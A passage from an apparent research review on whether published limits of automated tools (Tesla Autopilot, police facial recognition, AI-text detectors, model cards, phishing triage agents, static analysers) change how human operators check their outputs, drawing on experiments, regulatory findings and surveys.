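| Garbage bag | No | 31 | 9 (29%) |
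| Car | Yes | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| Garbage bag | Yes | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| All | | 76 | 21 (28%) |

All 16 drivers who had only written instructions were in the group that met the garbage bag and did not have to keep their hands on the wheel. Everyone in the other three groups had classroom training, and 12 of them crashed. So at least 12 of the 60 classroom-trained drivers hit an obstacle of a kind that the trainers had mentioned. Some drivers might have thought it safer to run over a bag than to swerve, but drivers hit the car (8 of 30) about as often as the bag (13 of 46).

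All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds, so inattention in the final moments doesn't explain the crashes. Yet the 21 who crashed never braked, about half of them never began to steer, and a third never put a hand on the wheel. Afterwards, 95% of the 21 said they had expected the car to act. They resemble the students in the Berlin experiments who called up all the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

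The drivers gave these answers after crashing, so they may be partly excuses. Only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed, but Pipkorn and colleagues also collected the trust ratings after the event and acknowledge that the outcome may have influenced the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, 25 of the 46 drivers with high trust avoided the obstacle.

As in the Berlin experiments, everyone received the warning, so nobody knows how many would have crashed without it. The experiment does show that people can be warned about a failure condition that is easy to recognise and still recognise it too late to act. An office worker with a locked folder can take a minute to remember the scanner's help page, but these drivers had about three seconds to realise that the object ahead was one of those they had heard about.

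Advance information may also make people calmer about a failure without making them more watchful. In a simulator experiment with 47 people, some learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also experienced one such stop during practice. The others learned only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. Before the main drive, the first group trusted the car about as much as the second (5.19 and 5.33 on a seven-point scale).

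When the car then malfunctioned during the drive, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among people without the information, but only from 5.75 to 5.67 among people who had it. The groups had only 11 and 12 members, and the practice stop may have mattered more than the explanation. The car also announced its malfunction and stopped safely, so the experiment can't show whether informed drivers would notice a silent failure sooner. The result fits evidence from the camouflaged-soldier studies that explaining a tool's errors can protect people's trust in it.

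### Tesla's warnings and the recall of Autopilot

Tesla has warned in its owner's manual that its cruise control may not brake for a stationary vehicle if the car ahead moves out of the lane at high speed. That is almost exactly the situation on the Swedish track. The company also tells drivers to stay "fully attentive" and keep their hands on the wheel when using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. Drivers would see the first warning only if they read the manual, but the car itself prompts them to keep hold of the wheel.

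The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reviewed 956 crashes from before August 2023 in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path in 211 of them, and 13 of these crashes were fatal. In 109 cases, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact in 59 of these cases, and at least ten seconds before in 19.

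The investigators also had data on what 135 drivers did just before impact, and 82% of them did not brake or braked only in the last second. The drivers had nevertheless passed the checks Tesla then used to make sure they were paying attention. Fortune (2022) had already reported the regulator's finding that many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, and still failed to act. Holding the wheel also made no visible difference on the Swedish track.

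NHTSA put much of the blame on the system's design. It found that Tesla let people use the system in a wide range of conditions with only weak checks on the driver. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors generally use more modest words such as "assist". A driver who has read the manual has therefore received conflicting messages from Tesla, and sees the name far more often than the manual.

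In December 2023, Tesla recalled the affected cars to install software meant to keep drivers more attentive. The recall's official subject is "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". By January 2026, 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars had received the software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Soon after the recall, the regulator questioned whether the software was enough. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving cars with the new software. In tests with the cabin camera obscured, the regulator found no difference in when the warnings to the driver began.

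The problem has continued. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a congressman's letter about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. In March 2026, the regulator stepped up an investigation of 3.2 million cars with Full Self-Driving over concern that the system may fail to warn drivers in poor visibility. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) reported on further deaths in federal crash records, parts of which the public cannot see.

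### Facial recognition matches as "investigative leads"

Police facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database, often of mug shots, and returns the people who look most similar. US police departments commonly have a policy that these matches are only leads, which officers must back up with other evidence. A match is an alarm rather than a passing result, so an officer who wrongly relies on one makes a commission error.

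The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) is the most detailed account of what officers do with these leads. Reporters identified 75 departments that use the software, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the remaining 23, spread across 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

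The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments with at least one such arrest, not the share of arrests that broke the rules. The 23 departments are not a random sample, since few departments keep such records. Those that keep careful records and share them may well be more disciplined than the rest.

The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches. In one case, police near St. Louis were looking for two men who had beaten a security guard on a train platform. A detective uploaded a blurry picture of one attacker, with a hood and surgical mask partly hiding his face. The software returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin's, though he had no apparent connection to the scene. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release, and took more than two years to clear his name.

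Two published limits applied to this search. Under the city's policy, facial recognition results were "nonscientific" and officers were not to use them as the sole basis for a decision. According to the program's user manual, the system needed a high-quality image to return accurate candidates. The second limit is a named failure condition that is easy to recognize, because anyone can see that a face is half covered. It isn't clear whether the detective had read either document. In court, he agreed that the steps leading to the arrest were not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

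The officers did look for confirmation, but from the guard, who had a brain injury and said that he remembered very little. They showed him six photographs, including Gatlin's. He first pointed to another man, and an officer then steered him towards Gatlin. Even a properly run lineup is weak confirmation of a match, because the software has already picked out someone who looks like the culprit and a witness is likely to pick the same person for that resemblance. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests involving facial recognition and attributes at least seven of them to lineups of this sort.

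A policy that only requires officers to "corroborate the match" therefore allows a check that adds almost no information. A safer policy would list what counts as corroboration, such as a fingerprint, a phone record or a confirmed location, and state that a witness's choice from a lineup containing the match does not count. Officers may also assume that someone else has done the checking. When Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, they relied partly on a state image examiner who had picked him out of hundreds of candidates. The Michigan State Police, however, told the Post that it relies on investigators to corroborate its leads.

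In a $300,000 settlement with Williams in 2024, Detroit agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek an arrest warrant for someone identified this way. The requirement turns the limitation statement into a step officers must complete. But other departments had similar requirements on paper, so its value will depend on whether anyone refuses warrant requests that lack the evidence.

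Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* blames the police. That is fair in the case of Nijeer Parks, whom New Jersey police arrested although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. It is also fair in the case of Jason Vernau. The software correctly identified him as the man in the footage, but a bank had sent Miami police footage of the wrong customer, and nobody checked Vernau's bank account. However, a researcher told the Post that nobody had independently tested the software the way police use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. Officers had general warnings and a warning about at least one specific condition, but no error rate for the searches they were running.

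### Detectors of AI-written text

OpenAI published accuracy figures when it released a free tool for recognising AI-written text in January 2023. On a set of difficult English texts, the tool labelled 26% of the AI-written ones "likely AI-written" and wrongly gave the same label to 9% of those written by people. OpenAI also warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts of under 1,000 characters, performed much worse in other languages, and should not be the main basis for a decision. These figures and warnings were in the announcement, so a teacher who followed a link straight to the detector could miss most of them.

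If a teacher checks 100 essays, 20 of them written by AI, then at the published rates the tool flags about 5 of the AI-written essays and 7 of the others, so only 42% of the flagged essays are AI-written. Of the roughly 88 essays it doesn't flag, about 15 are AI-written. A passing result is therefore of little use, because it lowers the probability that an essay is AI-written only from 20% to 17%.

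OpenAI withdrew its text detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy. It had disclosed this problem from the start but still offered the tool to the public for almost six months.

In another case, a published error rate clearly influenced an operator. Turnitin, a company whose software checks student work for plagiarism, added an AI detector in 2023 and said its false-alarm rate was about 1%. Vanderbilt University, which had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, calculated that the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. It switched the detector off in August 2023. The university also had other reasons, including a lack of information about how the detector worked.

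Vanderbilt's administrators had time to multiply the false-alarm rate by the number of papers, and the authority to stop using the tool. But a teacher looking at one flagged essay can easily mistake a 1% false-alarm rate for a 99% chance that the student cheated. A figure for how often a flag is right would be more useful, as it was for the drone operators, but the maker can't supply one that holds for every class because the share of students who use AI varies.

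### Why case records can't measure the benefit

Publishing the limits did not prevent the errors that led to these crashes and arrests. These cases can't show how many other errors it did prevent, because an avoided error usually leaves no record. Crash files don't include the driver who remembers the manual and brakes for a stopped fire engine, and arrest records don't include the officer who drops a weak match.

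Suppose 1,000 drivers come upon an obstacle that their car ignores, and 280 of them crash. If 500 would have crashed without the warning in the manual, the warning prevented 220 crashes. If the same 280 would have crashed anyway, it prevented none. Investigators who study only the crashes cannot tell which is true, because in both cases they find 280 drivers who had access to a warning. The finding that 82% of drivers braked late or not at all also comes only from crashes, so it does not describe everyone who uses Autopilot.

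Vanderbilt's decision is on record only because the university published its reasons. Switching off the detector prevented false accusations but also meant missing any real cases it would have caught, so the effects of a limitation statement can include lost detections as well as prevented errors.

Case records are still useful for finding where a statement failed. The St. Louis policy did not define an adequate check, and Tesla's hands-on-wheel prompts measured something only weakly related to readiness to act. A maker or a police department can correct these faults without knowing the size of the overall effect.

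Researchers could estimate that effect by comparing arrests before and after departments adopt a rule like Detroit's, provided that the departments log every search, including those that produce no leads. Tesla's recall offered a similar opportunity, because two million cars received the new software over time. But NHTSA found that Tesla's own data largely cover crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. A comparison based on those data could easily miss a change in less violent crashes.

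### Do disclaimers mainly shift the blame?

A maker may publish a limit to protect itself rather than its users. After a crash, a carmaker can point out that it told drivers to stay attentive. After a wrongful arrest, a software company can point to the words "investigative lead only", and the police department can point to its policy. Responsibility then shifts to the driver or the officer, while the tool stays the same.

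This is especially unfair if the operator could not have done what the disclaimer required. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* explains why supervising a car is hard. People are bad at staying vigilant while automation does the work, their minds wander when the task is monotonous, and they need time to regain their grasp of the situation, which a sudden failure may not allow. A maker that tells drivers to remain fully attentive is giving them a task it has good reason to expect many of them to fail.

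However, publishing a tool's limits does not necessarily relieve its maker of responsibility. Tesla had told drivers to pay attention, but NHTSA still described their misuse of Autopilot as foreseeable and judged the system's "controls and warnings" insufficient, which led to a recall. Whether a disclaimer shifts the blame depends largely on regulators and courts, which can hold a maker responsible for misuse it could have predicted.

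Operators also need the information whatever the maker's motive for publishing it. Removing the warning about stationary vehicles from Tesla's manual would leave careful drivers worse off without making the car better at braking for them. Published limits can help people other than the operator, too. Gatlin's lawyer argued in court that the picture of the attacker was too poor to produce a reliable match, and the program's manual supports her argument. If the maker had said nothing about image quality, she would have found it harder to challenge the match.

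The objection therefore applies more to certain disclaimers than to disclosure itself. "The driver must remain attentive at all times" mostly assigns responsibility, because it doesn't indicate when the car is likely to fail. "The car may not brake for a stopped vehicle when the car ahead changes lanes" gives drivers something specific to watch for. Even so, at least a fifth of the classroom-trained drivers in Sweden crashed after hearing about objects in the lane. A manufacturer that knows of such results has reason to fix the braking or add a warning in the car, even if the manual already describes the problem accurately.

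## Studies of model cards and other AI documentation

Developers usually state an AI model's limits in a model card, a short document that also covers the model's intended uses and test results. Laboratories publish longer system cards for their most powerful models. Researchers have counted how many cards mention limits and asked people whether the cards are easy to read. They have paid much less attention to whether reading a card changes how people check the model's output.

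### What the original proposal asked for

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. Commercial face-recognition software had worked poorly for some groups, such as darker-skinned women, and this came to light only after companies had deployed it. Mitchell and her co-authors wanted developers to look for such failures before release and publish the results in one or two pages.

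Their card has nine sections. Developers are supposed to break down test results by groups of people and by conditions such as lighting, because a single overall score can hide a serious weakness. The section on intended use also lists unsuitable uses, an idea that comes from warning labels on food and toys. One example is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or a piece of one. This named failure condition is easy to apply because anyone can see that a text is very short.

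The paper includes two sample cards. The card for a smile detector gives the "false omission rate", the share of "not smiling" verdicts that are wrong. This rate is the residual risk, but it applies only where smiles are about as common as in the test photographs. The other card describes a detector of toxic online comments, which is itself a safety tool. That card reports only how well the detector's scores separate toxic comments from harmless ones. A moderator could not work out from this how many of the comments that pass are toxic.

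Mitchell and colleagues list intended readers for model cards, including developers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, policymakers and people affected by the model's decisions. They do not separately list operators, such as moderators, who see only a finished product's output. They leave for future work the question of how different readers interpret cards, and they acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

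### From the card to the person at the screen

Suppose a model that summarises text ignores everything after the first 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, and its model card includes this limit. A software company builds the model into a product that checks contracts for unusual terms. A clerk uses the product to check a ten-page contract with an unusual clause on page eight. The model does not process that page, so the product reports "no unusual terms found".

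The published limit can lead the clerk to read page eight only if five things happen: the model's developer writes the limit down, someone at the software company finds the card, that person understands what 1,024 tokens would mean for contracts, the company tells the clerk, and the clerk remembers it when a long contract arrives. If each step succeeded four times out of five, independently of the others, the limit would affect the clerk's decision only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

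A card can also prevent errors when an engineer reads it and acts on the limit. The engineer might make the product display "only the first two pages were checked", or split long contracts into short pieces. If the contracts are split, the clerk misses fewer clauses without hearing about the limit or working any differently. A study that recorded only how often clerks check would count that card as a failure.

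### How often developers write limits down

Large-scale data exist only for the first step. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On 1 October 2022 the site held 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card. A program searched each card for keywords that indicate particular sections.

Only 17.4% of the cards had a section on limitations, compared with 74.3% that had one on training. About 7.5% of all models on the site, including those without a card, had a limitations section. Users were better served than this suggests, because models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads and popular models had fuller cards. But even among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, only 39% had a limitations section. The share of cards with one was also falling over time.

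The limitations sections that did exist varied in usefulness. About 30% discussed limits of the data and 27% limits of the model, such as the 1,024-token cut-off in the example above. Disclaimers such as "not intended for production" appeared in 12% of all limitations sections, but in 89% of those on the top 100 cards. About half of the sections on those popular cards also discussed limits of the model, so a reader would often find both a general warning and something more specific. Liang and colleagues mention an internal Hugging Face study in which the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write.

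These figures are four years old, and more recent surveys update them only partly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and reports that developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. Its sample was probably much better documented than the average model, because more than 90% of its cards included evaluation metrics, while Liang and colleagues found an evaluation section in only 15.4% of theirs. *Learning From the Best* (2026) looked at 18 cards of popular models and found something about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. That is a looser test than having a limitations section, and with only 18 cards, the true share among popular models could be about 40% to 85%.

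The largest recent survey covers a different kind of document, the AI bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of what an AI model consists of and where its parts come from. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) analysed about 97,500 of these lists, which software had generated for models on the site. The lists were weakest on the kind of information that belongs in a model card, and technical limitations were among the items that were often missing or thin. Some of the gaps may come from the software, which could have overlooked limitations that developers did describe. A company that vets models by reading only the generated list would miss a limitation whether the developer left it out or the software overlooked it.

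All of these surveys count words or sections. None tested the models to see whether the stated limits were correct or whether the developer had left out the most important one, so a complete card could still be misleading.

### New cards for 42 popular models

Liang and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a controlled trial of model cards. They chose 42 models that were among the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-authored the study wrote a detailed card for each model. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and the average length was almost 600 words. The researchers added 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after with those of 92 similar models that received no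 new card.

| Models | Change in weekly downloads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 with cards added in the week of 7 November | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Control models for that week | +2.4% | +0.5% to +4.4% |
| 16 with cards added in the week of 14 November | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |
| Control models for that week | No significant change | Not stated |

The larger group of models therefore did no better than its controls, while the smaller group did much better (*p* = .01). Across all 42 models, downloads rose by about 12% on average, but nearly all of the increase came from 16 models. With so few, an unrelated surge of interest in two or three of them could account for much of the result.

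Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger group. This explanation is weak, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after the upload for both groups. The holiday would also have affected the control models. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups, since their confidence intervals do not overlap. Liang and colleagues call the results preliminary and recommend larger randomised studies.

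Even if the 29% figure were reliable, it would show only that more people had adopted the models, not how they made decisions about the outputs. Nobody recorded whether the people who downloaded a model had read the new section on its limits or acted on it. The cards also covered much more than limits, and clear instructions for running a model could attract users on their own.

More downloads could even mean more misuse. Suppose 1,000 people a week download a model and 100 of them use it for something it does badly. If a better card raises downloads by 29%, the share who misuse the model has to fall from 10% to under 7.8% to keep their number from growing. The card may well lower the share that much, since some people who read that the model is unsuitable for their purpose will choose another one. But those people would also lower the download count, so counting downloads makes one of the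 main benefits of a good limitations section look like a loss.

In the experiments with the mine detector and the camouflaged soldiers, people who learned about an aid's errors thought more highly of the aid. A full model card might likewise make a developer look competent and raise confidence in the model for reasons unrelated to the contents of the limitations section.

### What readers make of a card

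Interviews give some idea of whether people understand a card when they read it. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed ten specialists in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics a card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. All ten doubted that an analyst without special training would understand the card or know how to use the information. They said there was too much text to skim, and most complained about jargon. One objected that ethical statements on cards often amount to "there is some bias somewhere".

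The researchers then built an interactive version of the card. Readers could type in their own sentences, see how the model classified them, and compare its accuracy on different groups of sentences. The card displayed a warning when a group was too small for its score to be reliable. The warning was sensible because one of the specialists had at first believed that the model did well on a certain group, then changed their mind after noticing how few examples it had.

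Twenty analysts without formal training in machine learning tried both an ordinary model card and an interactive one, and 18 found the interactive card easier to read and understand. Fifteen said they would use it in their daily work, while four felt it offered too much at once. The comparison somewhat favoured the interactive card, since everyone saw the ordinary one first and then received a demonstration of the interactive one. But the analysts had specific reasons for their preference, such as the layout and the chance to try examples, so the order probably doesn't fully explain it.

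Crisan and colleagues hope that trying out a model will produce what they call productive scepticism, meaning doubt that leads people to ask better questions. This is plausible, because someone who types a sarcastic sentence and gets a positive label from the model has seen it fail, and in the Berlin experiments seeing a failure had more effect than a warning. But the analysts did not go on to classify a week's worth of customer reviews, so we can't tell from the interviews whether their doubts would have lasted or focused on the sentences the model gets wrong.

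An interviewer also hands people the card and asks them to look at it, so the card always gets read. One of the specialists pointed out that some people read all the documentation in advance, while others look at it only when they run into a problem. The second group will rarely read about a blind spot in time, because when the tool wrongly passes something, they see no problem to look up.

### Legal duties in the European Union

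The European Union's AI Act requires documentation for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Under Article 13, providers must supply instructions for use that state how accurate the system is and describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate.

Article 14 requires the provider to design and supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, decide not to use its output, and stop it if necessary. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

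Together, these articles cover more of the route from developer to clerk than a voluntary card does, because they require someone to write down the system's limits and pass them to the organisation that uses it. They are weakest at the last step, which is making the clerk aware of those limits. A provider could try to do that with a paragraph in a manual or an hour of training. In Vicente and Matute's tissue experiment, even students who ended with a fairly accurate idea of the AI's error rate had accepted many of its wrong labels. Article 14's requirement that people can override the system may matter more, provided they also have time to check a result.

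Nobody can evaluate these duties yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027. For AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They require the makers of those models to tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations, but they don't require the makers to tell the clerk.

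### The US rule on clinical decision support

The United States has required disclosure in one field and is about to stop. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified health-record software have had to disclose information about any predictive tool they supply with it, such as an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such software. The requirement covers 31 items, called source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), they include who paid for the tool, the patients it is meant for, its known risks and limits, and its performance. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosed information to a nutrition label.

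The health department proposed dropping the requirement in December 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the department said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or changed even one of the items. Software makers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them. In October, Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule eliminates the cards. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

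The department's argument is worth taking seriously, because a nurse on a night shift is unlikely to read 31 items about a sepsis alert. But the lack of public evidence is weak support for it if nobody was collecting any. For a different function of the same software, the department cites counts reported by makers, including 66 million medications that one company's customers had reconciled with patients' records. Makers could presumably also have counted how often anyone opened the source attributes. The rule had been in force for less than a year, and the makers who described clinicians' lack of interest bore the cost of complying with it.

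A large majority of the public comments opposed dropping the requirement. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters argued the main readers had always been the hospital committees that buy and supervise such tools, not clinicians. The department had reasoned similarly when it introduced the requirement, estimating that hospitals would choose more sensitive tools and that the resulting improvement in sepsis detection would save up to $3 billion over ten years. One committee member who reads a card properly before a purchase could affect thousands of patients, yet a log would record only one reader. But the department had found no published research showing that the requirement improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI, so the case for committees as readers is also unproven.

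Better purchasing decisions would help only partly with safety tools. A committee can reject a sepsis alert that misses too many cases in patients with weakened immune systems. But if it buys the alert because the alternatives are worse, a nurse caring for such a patient still needs to know that the lack of an alert is weaker evidence than usual that the patient doesn't have sepsis.

### Following one limit to a decision

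None of these studies tests whether a limitation stated in a model card changes what operators do after a passing result. The surveys examine only the text of the cards, the interviews record readers' opinions, and the 42-model trial measures downloads. It is therefore unknown how often operators learn of a stated limitation, and whether those who do check more in the affected cases or trust the whole tool a little less.

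Researchers could test this with the contract example by giving software teams the same model to build into a product and stating the 1,024-token limit on the card for a random half of the teams. Clerks would then use the finished products on long and short contracts, some with an unusual clause near the end. The researchers would record whether each team opened the card, changed the product or told the clerks about the limit, and how often the clerks read the rest of a contract after the product reported no problem. Separate counts for long and short contracts would show whether any extra checking went to the long ones, where the limit applies. The number of missed clauses would show whether a team had solved the problem without involving the clerks.

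Such a trial would be expensive because it would compare teams rather than individual clerks, and a few dozen teams might be too few to detect a moderate effect. Studying the effects of the changes in the law would be cheaper. Some US hospitals may keep the 31 items by writing them into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises, and researchers could compare how staff there and elsewhere respond to a silent sepsis alert. Hospitals that insist on the information are probably more careful in other ways, so the comparison would need records from before the rule changed. In Europe, researchers still have a year to collect such records before the first high-risk duties apply.

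## Security tools that publish what they miss

Some security teams record what each alarm they build can miss, and some programs pass their own limits on to other programs so that nobody has to remember them from a help page. Attackers can read a limitation statement as easily as operators can, a problem that medicine and driving do not have.

### Phishing detectors, described and experienced

Phishing e-mails imitate a trusted sender to get passwords or money. Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, ran two experiments in which people looked for phishing e-mails with the help of an automated detector. The researchers varied how reliable the detector was, how difficult the task was, whether participants read a description of the detector's reliability, and whether they received feedback on their choices.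 The project measured trust by how trustworthy people rated the warnings and by whether they followed them, as defined by Chen, Proctor and Li (2016) in *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*.

On both measures, feedback helped people match their trust to the detector's reliability. The description affected only the ratings. This fits Barg-Walkow and Rogers's finding that a stated reliability can change what people think of an aid without changing how they use it.

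A related online experiment tested misses and false alarms separately. Its 510 participants each classified 20 e-mails with an aid that was right 60% or 90% of the time. The aid's errors were all false alarms for some participants and all misses for others. Reading the aid's exact accuracy rate did not by itself make people more accurate, but feedback did. People agreed too often with the 60% aid when its errors were misses, and feedback reduced this.

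They could not have told from the percentage which verdicts to doubt. Suppose that half of the 20 e-mails were phishing. An aid that was 60% correct and whose only errors were misses would catch 2 of the 10 phishing e-mails and mark the other 18 e-mails as legitimate, 8 of them wrongly. All of its alarms would be right, but 44% of its all-clears would be wrong. An aid whose only errors were false alarms could also be 60% correct, and all of its all-clears would be right.

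An employer could give such feedback by sending staff harmless test messages that the filter lets through, then telling them what the messages were.

### Professional analysts and an all-clear that is 95% correct

The closest study of professionals is a trial of a Microsoft AI agent that sorts e-mails reported by employees as suspicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave 167 security analysts 25 real e-mails each to classify. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and read that its "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and its "not malicious" ones about 95% correct. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. The agent had made no errors on these e-mails, so Bono planted some, including one malicious e-mail in each analyst's queue that the agent appeared to have cleared.

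Analysts who saw the verdicts missed that e-mail 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. They did better on the harmless e-mails the agent had cleared, wrongly calling 14% malicious, compared with 35%. They accepted more of the agent's all-clears than the control group did, whether right or wrong.

They may have been responding sensibly to the figure they read. In each queue, 19 of the 20 all-clears were right. Analysts scored four points for identifying a malicious e-mail and one for clearing a harmless one. At the reported error rates, those who saw the verdicts would have scored about 18.5 points on these 20 e-mails and the controls about 15.7, while someone who accepted every all-clear would have scored 19. The controls' greater suspicion would have been worthwhile only if catching a malicious e-mail were worth about 14 times as much as clearing a harmless one. That may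 well be true where one stolen password can expose a whole network.

No group saw the verdicts without the stated accuracy, so the trial can't show how much stating the accuracy contributed. The order of the e-mails could also have affected the results, because the agent group saw the cleared e-mails last, after a run of e-mails marked malicious, while the controls saw everything in random order. A third group had the agent's order without its verdicts, but Bono compares missed e-mails only between the other two groups.

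The product normally closes e-mails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono supports this practice because analysts mostly agree with the agent's all-clears. The argument is reasonable if analysts know only that an all-clear is 95% likely to be right, because then they have no reason to review one cleared e-mail rather than another. If they also knew what kind of phishing the agent tends to clear, they could review a few of the 20 and leave the rest closed.

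### How little security research measures misses

Few other studies come as close. *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms* (Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera, 2026) found 17 experiments and field studies on how people respond to security warnings and learn from them. None formally measured whether trust matched a warning system's reliability or tested whether an effect lasted. The search was deliberately narrow, so the 17 studies don't represent all research on warnings. A phishing-warning experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (2021) did vary whether people learned the system's accuracy. According to the summary in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), the accuracy rate itself had more influence than any other feature tested, including whether the system disclosed the rate.

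There is even less evidence about software developers. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether developers review more of the code a scanner has passed after learning how many flaws it misses. Research on developers' difficulties with scanners has mostly been about false alarms instead. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) found complaints about false alarms in more than two thirds of the papers it reviewed, nearly twice as many as mentioned the next most common complaint. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) reports that developers at Microsoft told Christakis and Bird they would accept some misses in return for far fewer false alarms. That preference makes sense for people who have to investigate every alarm, but it also encourages toolmakers to build scanners that raise fewer alarms and miss more flaws.

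Developers often can't find out a tool's miss rate because nobody has measured it. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 scanners of this kind. In 182 papers, researchers reported how many vulnerabilities a tool found, but only 39 papers reported the share of existing vulnerabilities it caught. To calculate that share, researchers need a collection of programs whose flaws are all known, and they seldom have one.

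Practitioners do worry about misses. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. They ranked overreliance on language models as a greater concern than invented facts, yet many wanted to adopt the models because their competitors were doing so. One argued for tuning the models towards false alarms, since an analyst can review and discard a false alarm, whereas a missed attack does far more harm. Such tuning may also make analysts rely less on all-clears, as people did in the blurred-digit experiment when the alarms were less accurate, but it gives analysts more alarms to review.

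### Code analysers and the features they ignore

A miss rate is hard to measure, but a maker can often say which conditions cause misses. Researchers who build static analysers, which inspect a program's code without running it, have worked on this in detail. A sound analysis accounts for everything the program could do, so a report with no warnings proves that the program has no errors of the kind the analyser looks for.

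Livshits and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, wrote that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that was fully sound. Designers leave gaps on purpose. JavaScript's "eval" command, for example, runs a piece of text as code. A sound analyser would have to assume that the text could do anything, which would produce too many warnings for anyone to use. Practical analysers may therefore treat the command as doing nothing, unless they can work out in advance what the text will be.

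Livshits and colleagues call an analysis "soundy" if it is sound except for specific, well-identified features. They complained that papers mentioned these exceptions only in passing, so a casual reader could think the analysis was sound. They asked researchers to explain the general implications of the gaps and evaluate how they affect the programs under test.

The second request matters because a precise exception can still be useless. A developer told that an analysis is "sound except for eval" can search a program for the command in seconds. But very few large JavaScript programs avoid eval, so the exception applies to almost every program the developer will check. The warning about locked folders was useful because it covered only a tenth of the items. If it had covered nearly all of them, the operator would have had to check everything or nothing, just as if the maker had named no condition.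 Livshits and colleagues suggest running the programs and comparing what they do with what the analysis predicted, which would show whether the ignored features matter in practice.

### Writing the assumptions into the program

A condition that applies to nearly every program may still apply to only a few lines in each. In *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions*, Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2012) had the analyser mark those lines. They point out that users who don't know an analyser's assumptions can't interpret the absence of warnings, so they have to test the whole program as if the analyser had never run. If the analyser records each assumption at the point in the code where it applies, a second tool can test only what is still in doubt.

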